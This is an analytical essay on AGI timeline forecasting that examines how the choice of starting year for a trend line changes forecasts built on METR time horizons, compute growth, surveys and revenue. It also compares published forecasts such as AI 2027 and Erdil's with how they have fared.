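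In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but weren't treated as a separate species or a potential superintelligence. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing new methods, using them in products, and getting people to adopt those products, and he points to a big gap between models and products. Methods can therefore improve rapidly without the economy changing rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts.

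This is a good reason to expect AI to change the economy slowly. It is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because AGI is a level of ability. A system that could do virtually any cognitive task in 2030 would be AGI even if companies took another thirty years to reorganise around it.

*AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 post by the economist Robin Hanson with additions up to 2017, forecasts AI ability directly from a long period of past progress. Hanson asked researchers with about twenty years in a subfield of AI how much of the distance to human-level ability the subfield had covered in that time. Most said 5 to 10% or less, and few had noticed any acceleration before about 2011. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning and Claire Cardie 20% for language processing, while Boi Faltings said that constraint solving had passed human level before the twenty years began. Hanson concluded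 that, at current rates, human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) turns such answers into dates. If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years, the whole distance would take T/f years at that rate, leaving T/f − T years to go. An answer of 5% in twenty years leaves 380 years, or 372 counted from 2020 if the researcher answered in 2012. AI Impacts applied the same formula to a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, who had worked in their fields for different lengths of time.

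| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |

Each researcher's baseline window starts in the year they entered the field. Estimates from those who started by 1996 imply a date 118 years later than estimates from those who started after 2006, although the first group has only eight people. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, which is consistent with 67% of respondents reporting acceleration. Newer researchers may also overrate the progress they have seen.

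The slow rates proved far too low, at least for language. Henry Kautz told Hanson in 2016 that AI had come 10% of the way in twenty years, with a noticeable acceleration in the last five. At the twenty-year average, the field would have covered another 5% by 2026. The best scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024.

Hanson also has an argument that doesn't depend on these estimates. In an article for The Blaze, Hanson, whose median date for human-level AI is about 2150, writes that impressive demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and that many people now see human-level AI as just around the corner, "once again". This history is the best reason to include the early decades, because a window that starts in 2012 contains none of AI's slumps, and a line fitted to it makes no allowance for another.

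Hanson would start to worry about AI displacing people when AI earned a large share of the world's income, which it was far from doing. But income depends on adoption as well as ability, so this test could give a late warning.

### Starting in 2012, 2020 or 2024

The case for starting in 2012 is that the basic method has stayed the same since then. Leading systems have been neural networks trained on large amounts of data with specialised chips, and spending on them has risen quickly for most of that time. Epoch AI, which prefers 2010, found that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year over the whole period. However, the early systems classified images or played games, and there is no common measure for comparing their capabilities with those of today's models.

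A trend line that starts in about 2020 covers only language models, which can be compared on a single measure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found that OpenAI's research compute and the time horizons of its models grew at roughly constant and nearly equal rates from about 2019 to 2025. If compute drives time horizons, those years belong to a single trend, and a forecaster does not need to start a new one in 2024.

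People who start the trend line in 2024 argue that developers found a new way to improve models. Epoch AI found that separate lines for reasoning models and older models gave the best forecasts on three of its four measures. The newest window starts in 2025, when AI began to help noticeably with research. METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had raised the value of their work. They typically estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these self-reported gains, but the gains suggest when AI's help with research became a new cause of progress.

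### The reference class problem

A sixty-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the classes of sixty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners. Each class has a different death rate, and more data on all three would not show which rate to use. The narrower class of sixty-year-old smokers who run marathons fits better but has few members. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

AI is a general-purpose technology, a research field with a history of disappointments, a family of methods that took off around 2012, and a product of training techniques that developers scaled up in 2024. Each description suggests a different set of past years to learn from, and the most specific one leaves the least data.

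People often try to settle this question by appealing to the "outside view". The term originally meant reference class forecasting, which means predicting from how often similar past cases turned out a certain way and setting aside the details of the present case. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI Futures Project's forecasts, argues in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people now use the term for many other things, including trend extrapolation, analogy, deference to experts and distrust of anything that sounds weird. He recommends that people permanently stop using the term and say which method they mean.

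This advice helps with the disagreement over starting years. Hanson describes the century-long estimate as an outside view calculation. Kokotajlo would call it trend extrapolation, the same method that gives dates before 2030 when applied to METR's time horizons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly by analogy. Calling all slow forecasts "the outside view" makes them seem to share a method that the fast forecasts don't use.

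One commenter replied that the point of tabooing a word is to remember why people formed the concept and to see whether breaking it down helps them reason, not to stop using the word for good. The commenter thought Kokotajlo's absolute wording had done harm because "taboo the outside view" had caught on as a slogan. The reply is fair, but more precise vocabulary is useful with or without a ban. In either case, a forecaster who says "trend extrapolation" still has to choose the year the trend starts.

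Another participant in the debate pointed out that good forecasters might extend a trend that has been straight for 20 years by another five, rather than pick five historical events and argue that a sixth will turn out the same way. If four years of data supported one year of forecasting, a record starting in 2012 would support a forecast of less than four years, one starting in 2019 about two years, and one starting at the beginning of 2024 about nine months. The four-to-one ratio is only an example, but most AGI forecasts based on recent trends extend them much further than it would allow.

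### Matching the causes of growth

A forecaster can choose the candidate period in which growth had the same causes they expect in the future. AI Impacts reasons similarly about its survey results. If research keeps accelerating, human-level AI may arrive sooner than the estimates imply, but if the recent acceleration is unrepresentative of the future, the longer estimates from experienced researchers may be better.

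| Starting year | Main causes of growth in the period | A forecaster should use it if they expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Several different methods, on slowly improving computers | New methods at irregular intervals, with slumps between them |
| 2012 | Fast-rising spending on neural networks | Spending to keep rising just as fast |
| 2020 | Larger language models and more data | Most gains to come from scale |
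| 2024 | Reinforcement learning and more computation per answer | Both to keep growing at recent rates |
| 2025 | The same, with growing help from AI in research | That help to keep increasing |

Under the same-causes criterion, a clear break in the data isn't enough reason to discard everything before it. A chip shortage, for example, could cause a large break, but a forecaster who expected the shortage to end would want the rate from before it. The criterion also allows different starting years for different inputs. A forecaster could estimate the growth of chip performance from a long record and the effect of reinforcement learning from a short one.

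The weakness of choosing a past period by what drove its growth is that people who disagreed about dates now have to agree on those causes. They also have to predict what will drive future growth, which is already part of the forecast. Sometimes no past period will match. For example, a forecaster who expects AI to do nearly all AI research has no comparable years to use, because AI has never done so.

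### The 2024 speed-up

The usual explanation for faster progress since 2024 is that developers scaled up reinforcement learning. The main argument that this was a one-time gain is that developers had used so little reinforcement learning before that they could increase it enormously at little cost.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. If reinforcement learning began at a millionth of the cost of pretraining, a million-fold increase, or twenty doublings, would make it as expensive as pretraining and only double the total cost. The next million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by about half a million. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. If training compute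 grows fivefold a year, it doubles about 2.3 times a year.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 measurements, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of compute spending. One commenter thought the slowdown was already visible in the time horizons at 80% success. To the commenter, these horizons seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly as reinforcement learning grew, and return to their earlier slope after OpenAI's o3, but at a higher level. Using more computation for each answer also helped, but it adds to the cost of every run.

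On the other hand, researchers may have found a better method with plenty of room for improvement. Kwa and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning may use compute more efficiently than pretraining does as tasks get longer. The AI Futures Project wrote in an early post that few people were thinking about long tasks in 2020, and that companies have since begun to work on them deliberately. It also argued that long projects rely on general abilities such as planning, memory and learning new skills. Once a model has these, going from a year-long task to a much longer one may require fewer new abilities than going from a one-second task to a day-long one.

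Capability scores so far suggest that the gain has lasted. In June 2026, 21 months after the first reasoning model, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still within about a point of the faster trend line. If the gain had faded by early 2026, scores would have been below the line. But the slope could have stayed steady while its causes changed, with reinforcement learning contributing less just as AI began to contribute more to research. In that case, a forecast that extends the slope relies on AI's contribution to research.

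The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. Suppose that time horizons double every seven months on the old trend and every 3.5 months during a two-year burst. By the end of the burst, they are about eleven times as long as they would have been on the old trend. If growth then returns to its old rate, every later milestone comes two years earlier than on the old trend. If the fast rate continues, the gap between the two trends keeps growing, and a target twenty doublings away takes 5.8 years instead of 11.7.

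### What caused the latest acceleration

The acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025 came too late to explain the one in 2024. One commenter argued that the 2024 change came at least 18 months before AI coding tools were of any real help. The two accelerations therefore probably had different causes, although both appear as steeper lines on capability indices.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks that other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. So even a window that starts in October 2025 may fail the same-causes criterion, because the causes may have changed within it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This counts against Todd's suggestion, in *Are the last 3 months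 the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Claude Mythos may have scored highly because of an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain.

The size of the acceleration also depends on which developers are included. METR found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.4 across all developers and 1.9 for Anthropic alone. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

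Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% estimate. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Suppose software progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. If extra labour is the only cause, effective labour must rise 5.3-fold. If R&D compute also doubles relative to its old trend, labour must rise only threefold. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls to less than half once the added R&D compute is counted. This result is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because Tadepalli's argument concerns compute used for experiments.

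Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report counted the years without AGI, separates two conclusions that people might draw from METR's assessment. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes it as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, because AI is already better at research than Davidson had realised and is improving faster. It is only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that point. An explosion requires a strong feedback loop, which Davidson divides into three stages:

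- More capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in capability recently produced a large increase in labour.
- More labour increases the total research effort. Progress roughly doubled in speed without a shortage of compute holding it back, which rules out the view that extra labour achieves little unless compute growth also speeds up. A shortage could still become important later.
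- More research effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks this stage is a little stronger than before, because some recent progress came from research getting easier, as with reinforcement learning.

Davidson argues that if progress has sped up, at least one stage must be stronger than before. If AI didn't supply much labour, each unit of research effort must have achieved more.

That argument depends on Davidson's premise that labour growth accelerated and compute growth did not. If Tadepalli is right that R&D compute also accelerated, it could explain part of the faster progress even if no stage of the loop became stronger. The third stage may also reflect one-time gains. Easy progress from reinforcement learning shows that research was productive for a while, but it is only weak evidence of how productive research will be after developers have used up the easy improvements. Davidson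 considers the evidence for accelerating progress real but far from overwhelming.

### A future slowdown in compute

A forecaster who correctly identifies what caused a past trend can still be wrong about the future, because those causes, such as spending, may change. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If spending quadrupled each year for three more years, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow growth before a lack of money does.

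Whitfill and colleagues estimated what a compute slowdown would do to time horizons. In their model, a longer time horizon comes from more training compute and better algorithms, and better algorithms come from compute spent on experiments. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, then

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant estimated from past data. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

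They checked part of this model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of language models, though they do not consider the test decisive. Models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so comparing them shows the effect of compute alone. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with training compute in roughly a straight line, with similar slopes across the families. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling the compute lengthened the horizon by 37%. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

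The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder targets because more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown begins.

Two variations test the assumptions. If algorithmic progress also depends on human researchers, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If extra compute gradually becomes less useful, as the flattening suggests, the delays get much longer, rising from two years to seven for a one-week horizon.

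The starting year matters here too, because it determines how much growth happens before the slowdown. The next table extends METR's trends from Claude Opus 4.5 to a time horizon of one work-year, under the assumption that the growth rate halves in January 2028.

| Starting year | Work-year horizon without a slowdown | With growth halved from January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | July 2030 | end of 2032 |
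| 2023 | December 2028 | late 2029 |
| 2024 | December 2027 | December 2027 |

The slowdown widens the gap between the earliest and latest dates from two and a half years to five. On the 2024 trend, AI reaches the target just before growth slows, so the slowdown has no effect. On the 2019 trend, it delays the date by two and a half years.

### Automated research

The compute model assumes that compute limits algorithmic progress, so it leaves out a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model holds only until such an explosion begins. METR's finding that progress sped up without faster growth in training compute already fits the model poorly, although extra compute for experiments could explain part of the speedup.

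If AI research were automated, a straight line extended from any past period would underestimate the pace of progress. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, even if the feedback loop is too weak to keep accelerating it. If the loop is strong, the speed-up would be far larger. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate take months. Cotra finds that naively extrapolating a compounding speed-up at Anthropic implies superintelligence within a year.

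Whether such an acceleration can continue depends on bottlenecks. METR found none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't check this conclusion. Governments or companies could also slow development on purpose, and the forecasts by Lifland and colleagues assume they don't.

The order of these changes matters as much as their size. If AI automates research before compute growth slows, a later shortage of money or chips may have little effect on when AGI arrives. If compute growth slows first, the remaining progress could take many more years. For this reason, some people at AI companies have described forecasts in which the probability of AGI peaks twice, once during the present build-up of computing power and once much later. A single trend line gives one date, which can fall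 between the peaks, when AGI is less likely to arrive.

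## Published forecasts that differ by baseline window

Published forecasts seldom differ only in their baseline window, because each forecaster also chooses a milestone, a curve and a current level. Separating the effect of the window from the effects of those other choices takes some arithmetic.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the longest window. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) charts how much computation a thousand dollars could buy from 1900 onwards and predicts human-level AI by 2029. A straight line through this record would give a late date because growth was slow at first. Kurzweil instead drew a curve whose doubling time shrinks from about three years early in the century to about one year at its end. The slow decades therefore count as evidence of acceleration and don't delay the forecast.

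Most forecasters since 2025 have worked from METR's time horizons. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the calculations behind the scenario's dates. The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts three times in 2026, in April, August and November. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the August revision. Ege Erdil, formerly at Epoch AI and now at Google DeepMind, expects AGI to take much longer. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) extrapolates Nvidia's revenue, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's latest median.

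| Forecaster | Date made | Milestone | Window or doubling time | Curve | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | Since 1900 | Shrinking doubling time | 2029 |
| Kwa and colleagues | March 2025 | Time horizon of one work-month | Since 2019, 7 months | Exponential | 2030 |
| Lifland, for *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 4.5 months, from three trends | Mixture of three shapes | 2027 |
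| Erdil | April 2025 | Automation of all remote work | Nvidia's revenue | Growth that slows | about 2045 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | 4 months | Superexponential | mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Three measures combined | Several | November 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Mainly the recent rate | Several | 2027 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | None given | None given | 2040 |

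The widest gap between forecasts made on the same date is 18 years, between Lifland's and Erdil's from April 2025. These forecasts differ in measure, milestone and curve as well as baseline window, so the gap is weak evidence of how much the starting year matters.

### How *AI 2027* combined three trends

The milestone in the 2025 forecast was a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer and 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

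Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. They compared three doubling times: 7 months on METR's tasks since 2019, 3.5 months on the same tasks since 2024, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified since late 2023. They considered the longer trends more robust, but the latest ones were faster, so they chose 4.5 months by judgement, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months.

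That is close to 4.3 months, the plain average of the three doubling times. Averaging the growth rates instead would have given a doubling time of 3.6 months, because fast trends count for more in an average of rates. Lifland's target was a time horizon of ten work-years, 16.3 doublings above 15 minutes, so the choice of averaging method alone can move the date by about a year.

The forecasters also had to choose a curve. In their model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before on a superexponential trend and 10% more on a subexponential one. The next table applies these rules to Lifland's target, counting from March 2025 and leaving out the model's other adjustments.

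| First doubling takes | Superexponential | Exponential | Subexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months (since 2024) | August 2027 | December 2029 | early 2036 |
| 4.5 months (their choice) | April 2028 | April 2031 | early 2039 |
| 7 months (since 2019) | end of 2029 | September 2034 | late 2046 |

On the exponential curve, using the 2019 trend instead of their compromise delays the date by nearly three and a half years. Switching from the exponential to the superexponential curve brings the date forward by three years, so the two choices matter about equally. The date also depends on the target time horizon. Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough, and exponential growth at their chosen rate reaches that in December 2028, more than two years before it reaches a ten-year horizon.

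Lifland gave the superexponential curve a 45% probability and Jurkovic gave it 40%, based partly on the doubling time having fallen from 7 months to 3.5. The recent data therefore both shortened the current doubling time used in the forecast and made further shortening more likely.

Their median from this method was 2027, earlier than most dates in the table, because the model also assumed that AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The forecasters later found a bug in their second model that overstated this speedup and made its median about nine months too early. Lifland's overall forecast was already later than the models', with a median of 2030.

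In December 2025 the group replaced both models. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) puts full coding automation three to five years later than before, in large part because the new model assumes less help from AI before then. The total shift is about as large as the one produced by lengthening the doubling time on the exponential curve from 4.5 to seven months.

### The updates of April, August and November 2026

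In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland cut his from 5.5 months to 4.5, and his median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. But the AI Futures Project lists other changes, including new models in the data. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-success time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

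A rough calculation can separate the effects of Kokotajlo's two main changes. If the 80% horizon starts at one hour, about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, and the doubling time stays constant, a horizon of three work-years is 12.6 doublings away and a horizon of one work-year is 11.0.

| Inputs | Months to the target |
|---|---|
| 5.5-month doubling, three-year target | 69 |
| 4-month doubling, three-year target | 50 |
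| 5.5-month doubling, one-year target | 60 |
| 4-month doubling, one-year target | 44 |

The doubling time accounts for two thirds to three quarters of the 25-month change, depending on which input is changed first. The actual median moved less, by about a year and a half, partly because growth can accelerate in the full model. Lifland's revision is easier to interpret because the update mentions no change in target. It moved the median by about a year and a half too, although new data on recent models also contributed.

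Both forecasters may have kept their original starting year. The old doubling time of 5.5 months nearly matches the 5.4 months METR originally measured from a 2023 start. After METR revised its tasks, the 2023 start gave 4.3 months, which is between the two new estimates. A forecaster who always started in 2023 would have made much the same revision. The group cites the new measurements as one reason for the change, along with later models that continued the fast trend since 2024.

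By August the group wanted alternatives to time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It added two measures: the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that the doubling time was five months. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so Lifland and colleagues arrive at May 2028.

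This estimate uses a window of only seven months. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 between September 2025 and April 2026, which means uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so the two may not be comparable. The model in the second survey, Mythos Preview, was also above Anthropic's usual trend. Correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, which Kokotajlo lengthened to five months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

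Using the uncorrected figure of two months would move the forecast for the Automated Coder from May 2028 to spring 2027. An error in the estimate of current uplift could shift the date more. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, and starting there would delay the date to spring 2030.

Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but AI Futures Project expected growth to slow, so it used median estimates of five- to sevenfold.

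All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him more confident. The agreement is weak evidence because the forecasters chose most of the inputs by judgement. They mostly avoided looking at the results first, but they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views. Their overall medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, a spread of 26 months among people using the same model.

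In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic led everyone who wrote the update to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Before that, Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them about AI progress, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%. Lifland and colleagues took the assessment to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

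| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent rate of progress in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
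| Uplift reported by staff, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. Its straight-line extrapolation is the closest thing to a forecast from the recent window alone, because it assumes no further acceleration. The update gives no matching date for the older rate, but a rough estimate is possible. At the recent rate, the target is eight to ten months away. If that rate is 1.9 times the older one, as METR found for Anthropic's benchmark scores, the older rate would reach the target in 15 to 19 months, between February and June 2028.

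On these assumptions, the choice of window moves the date by seven to nine months. That is much less than in the 2025 forecast, because the forecasters now think the target is close. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up. Across that range, the older rate gives dates from November 2027 to March 2029.

A Superhuman AI Researcher would not necessarily be AGI. The group's closest milestone to AGI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its members gave that a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence covers only the automation of AI research. Going from there to expert ability in every field may require data that AI companies cannot collect quickly. Faster-rising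 scores at Anthropic are no evidence about that step, so forecasters who expect it to be slow have little reason to move their AGI date as far as their date for automated AI research.

### Choices that can outweigh the window

In a note for METR on the limits of the time horizon paper, Thomas Kwa, one of its main authors, points out that one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and there is little data to estimate it from. The 22-year range is far wider than the gap between METR's trends starting in 2019 and 2024, which reach a work-year horizon two and a half years apart.

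Kwa also notes that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. This gap equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which adds about three years or more to a forecast that uses the doubling time since 2019. AGI would have to do this work too, so a forecaster who extends the software trend to AGI either ignores that delay or assumes that the gap will close.

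Differences between test tasks and ordinary work can shift a forecast as much as the choice of baseline window. Naam's factor of 33 between extrapolated horizons and OpenAI's internal one delays a forecast by nearly three years at a seven-month doubling time and by about a year and a half at 3.5 months. The shorter delay is about as long as the gap between the dates when METR's 2019 and 2024 trends reach work-month tasks.

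The size of the discrepancy depends on which estimates are compared. The factor of 33 comes from comparing estimates for the same model. For the *AI 2027* trajectory, Naam gets factors of 111 for OpenAI's data and 114 for Google's. The estimated 80% horizon for the best model available on 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes.

Naam's critics object, among other things, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks would have a large effect at this success rate, because if a fifth of a company's tasks were impossible, no model could exceed 80% success, however capable it was. The data are still useful for forecasting how much AI will help inside companies, but the factor of 33 may overstate the gap in ability.

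Erdil's forecasts depend much less on the baseline window than on the type of curve. In 2025, Erdil estimated that automating all remote work would correspond to about $20 trillion a year in revenue, and extrapolated Nvidia's revenue to that level. With constant percentage growth, revenue would reach it in seven or eight years. But since early 2023, annualised revenue had been rising by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years.

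Here the recent window gives the later date, the reverse of the usual pattern. Erdil considered the straight line far too pessimistic but took it as a sign that growth would slow. Erdil's precedent is internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s and has at most doubled twice since 2000, after inflation. Erdil therefore used an intermediate curve, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling of revenue. Erdil says the exact percentage affects the date, but any reasonable slowdown puts it several decades away.

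A second argument in the same essay uses the cost of computing. If that cost keeps falling at its present rate, spending $10 trillion a year on data centres in 20 years' time would buy about ten times the estimated computing power of all human brains. This calculation does extend a past trend, but it also assumes that AI workers will at first need at least as much computation as the people they replace.

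The 2040 median from November 2026 comes with no trend line. In the discussion Patel published, Erdil says he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI could greatly speed up its own development without more computing hardware. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Choosing a different starting year would not settle their disagreement, because AI has not yet done its own research without people.

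The disagreement also predates the accelerations of 2024 and 2025. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from when Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, the participants estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was four years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. For similar milestones, Erdil's estimate fell to about 20 years in April 2025 and 14 in November 2026. Recent progress has clearly influenced his estimate, although it isn't calculated from a trend line fitted to a particular window.

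### How the forecasts have fared

Forecasts that gave a lot of weight to the long trend have mostly been too slow. In January 2026, Cotra started from the trend since 2019 and forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* gives Cotra's 20th-to-80th-percentile range as 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so one more doubling in the remaining ten months would reach 24 hours.

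Restarting METR's trends from that measurement gives end-of-2026 forecasts of 38 hours for the 2019 trend, 69 for the 2023 trend and 157 for the 2024 trend. Even the 2019 slope would have put the forecast near the top of Cotra's range, because much of the error came from the starting level. Cotra's revised guess of more than 100 hours requires a doubling time of about 3.5 months or less.

The measurement was noisy, but of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had also solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Cotra also argued that growth might become superexponential, because month-long projects are often collections of shorter tasks, and an AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work may be able to complete much larger projects by dividing them up.

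Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, made a similar mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts were therefore about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress followed the new one. In August 2025, for example, Todd forecast a score of 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Todd also blames a misunderstanding of how test scores grow, so the baseline window explains only part of this error.

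An August 2025 forecast by ryan_greenblatt also used a rate between those of the two windows. It assumed that time horizons would double every 170 days, after doubling about every 135 days that year and every 210 days over the longer record. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, this gives a horizon of two weeks of work around the start of 2028. The 2025 rate would have given mid-2027 and the long-run rate mid-2028. Because progress in 2025 seemed only modestly faster than before, ryan_greenblatt also lowered the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

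By 2026, adding a few models had shortened the doubling time estimated from 2025 alone by a fifth. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts it at roughly 3.5 months (107 days) and describes several later models as above expectations. Forecasters who react to each new estimate will therefore move their dates back and forth more than the underlying progress justifies.

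*AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred on most measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted that AI would automate coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take 32 months, and the scenario's year of rapid progress would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staffing moves that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

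Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the 2025 model, so their doubling time did not cause the shortfall. They grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally published, but that curve contained an error. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower than predicted, reaching 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of 85%. AI's effect on research productivity was also behind the prediction, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. Averaging the 15 individual predictions, seven of which concern compute, gives 75% instead of 65%.

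The group raised its grade for the pace to 70% to 90% in August 2026, and in November it estimated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Multiplying all the scenario's dates by the February grade would have meant extending another short trend, based on less than a year of results.

Forecasts from short windows have also failed badly. The 3.4-month doubling time for training compute, fitted to results from 2012 to 2017, soon proved far too short. The recent successes of short windows come mostly from one episode, the acceleration since 2024, so they don't show that the latest window is generally best.

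An older forecast by Cotra went wrong because of the baseline it used for algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that efficiency would improve by 30% a year, but the actual figure was 200%, according to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet result, which describes small models.

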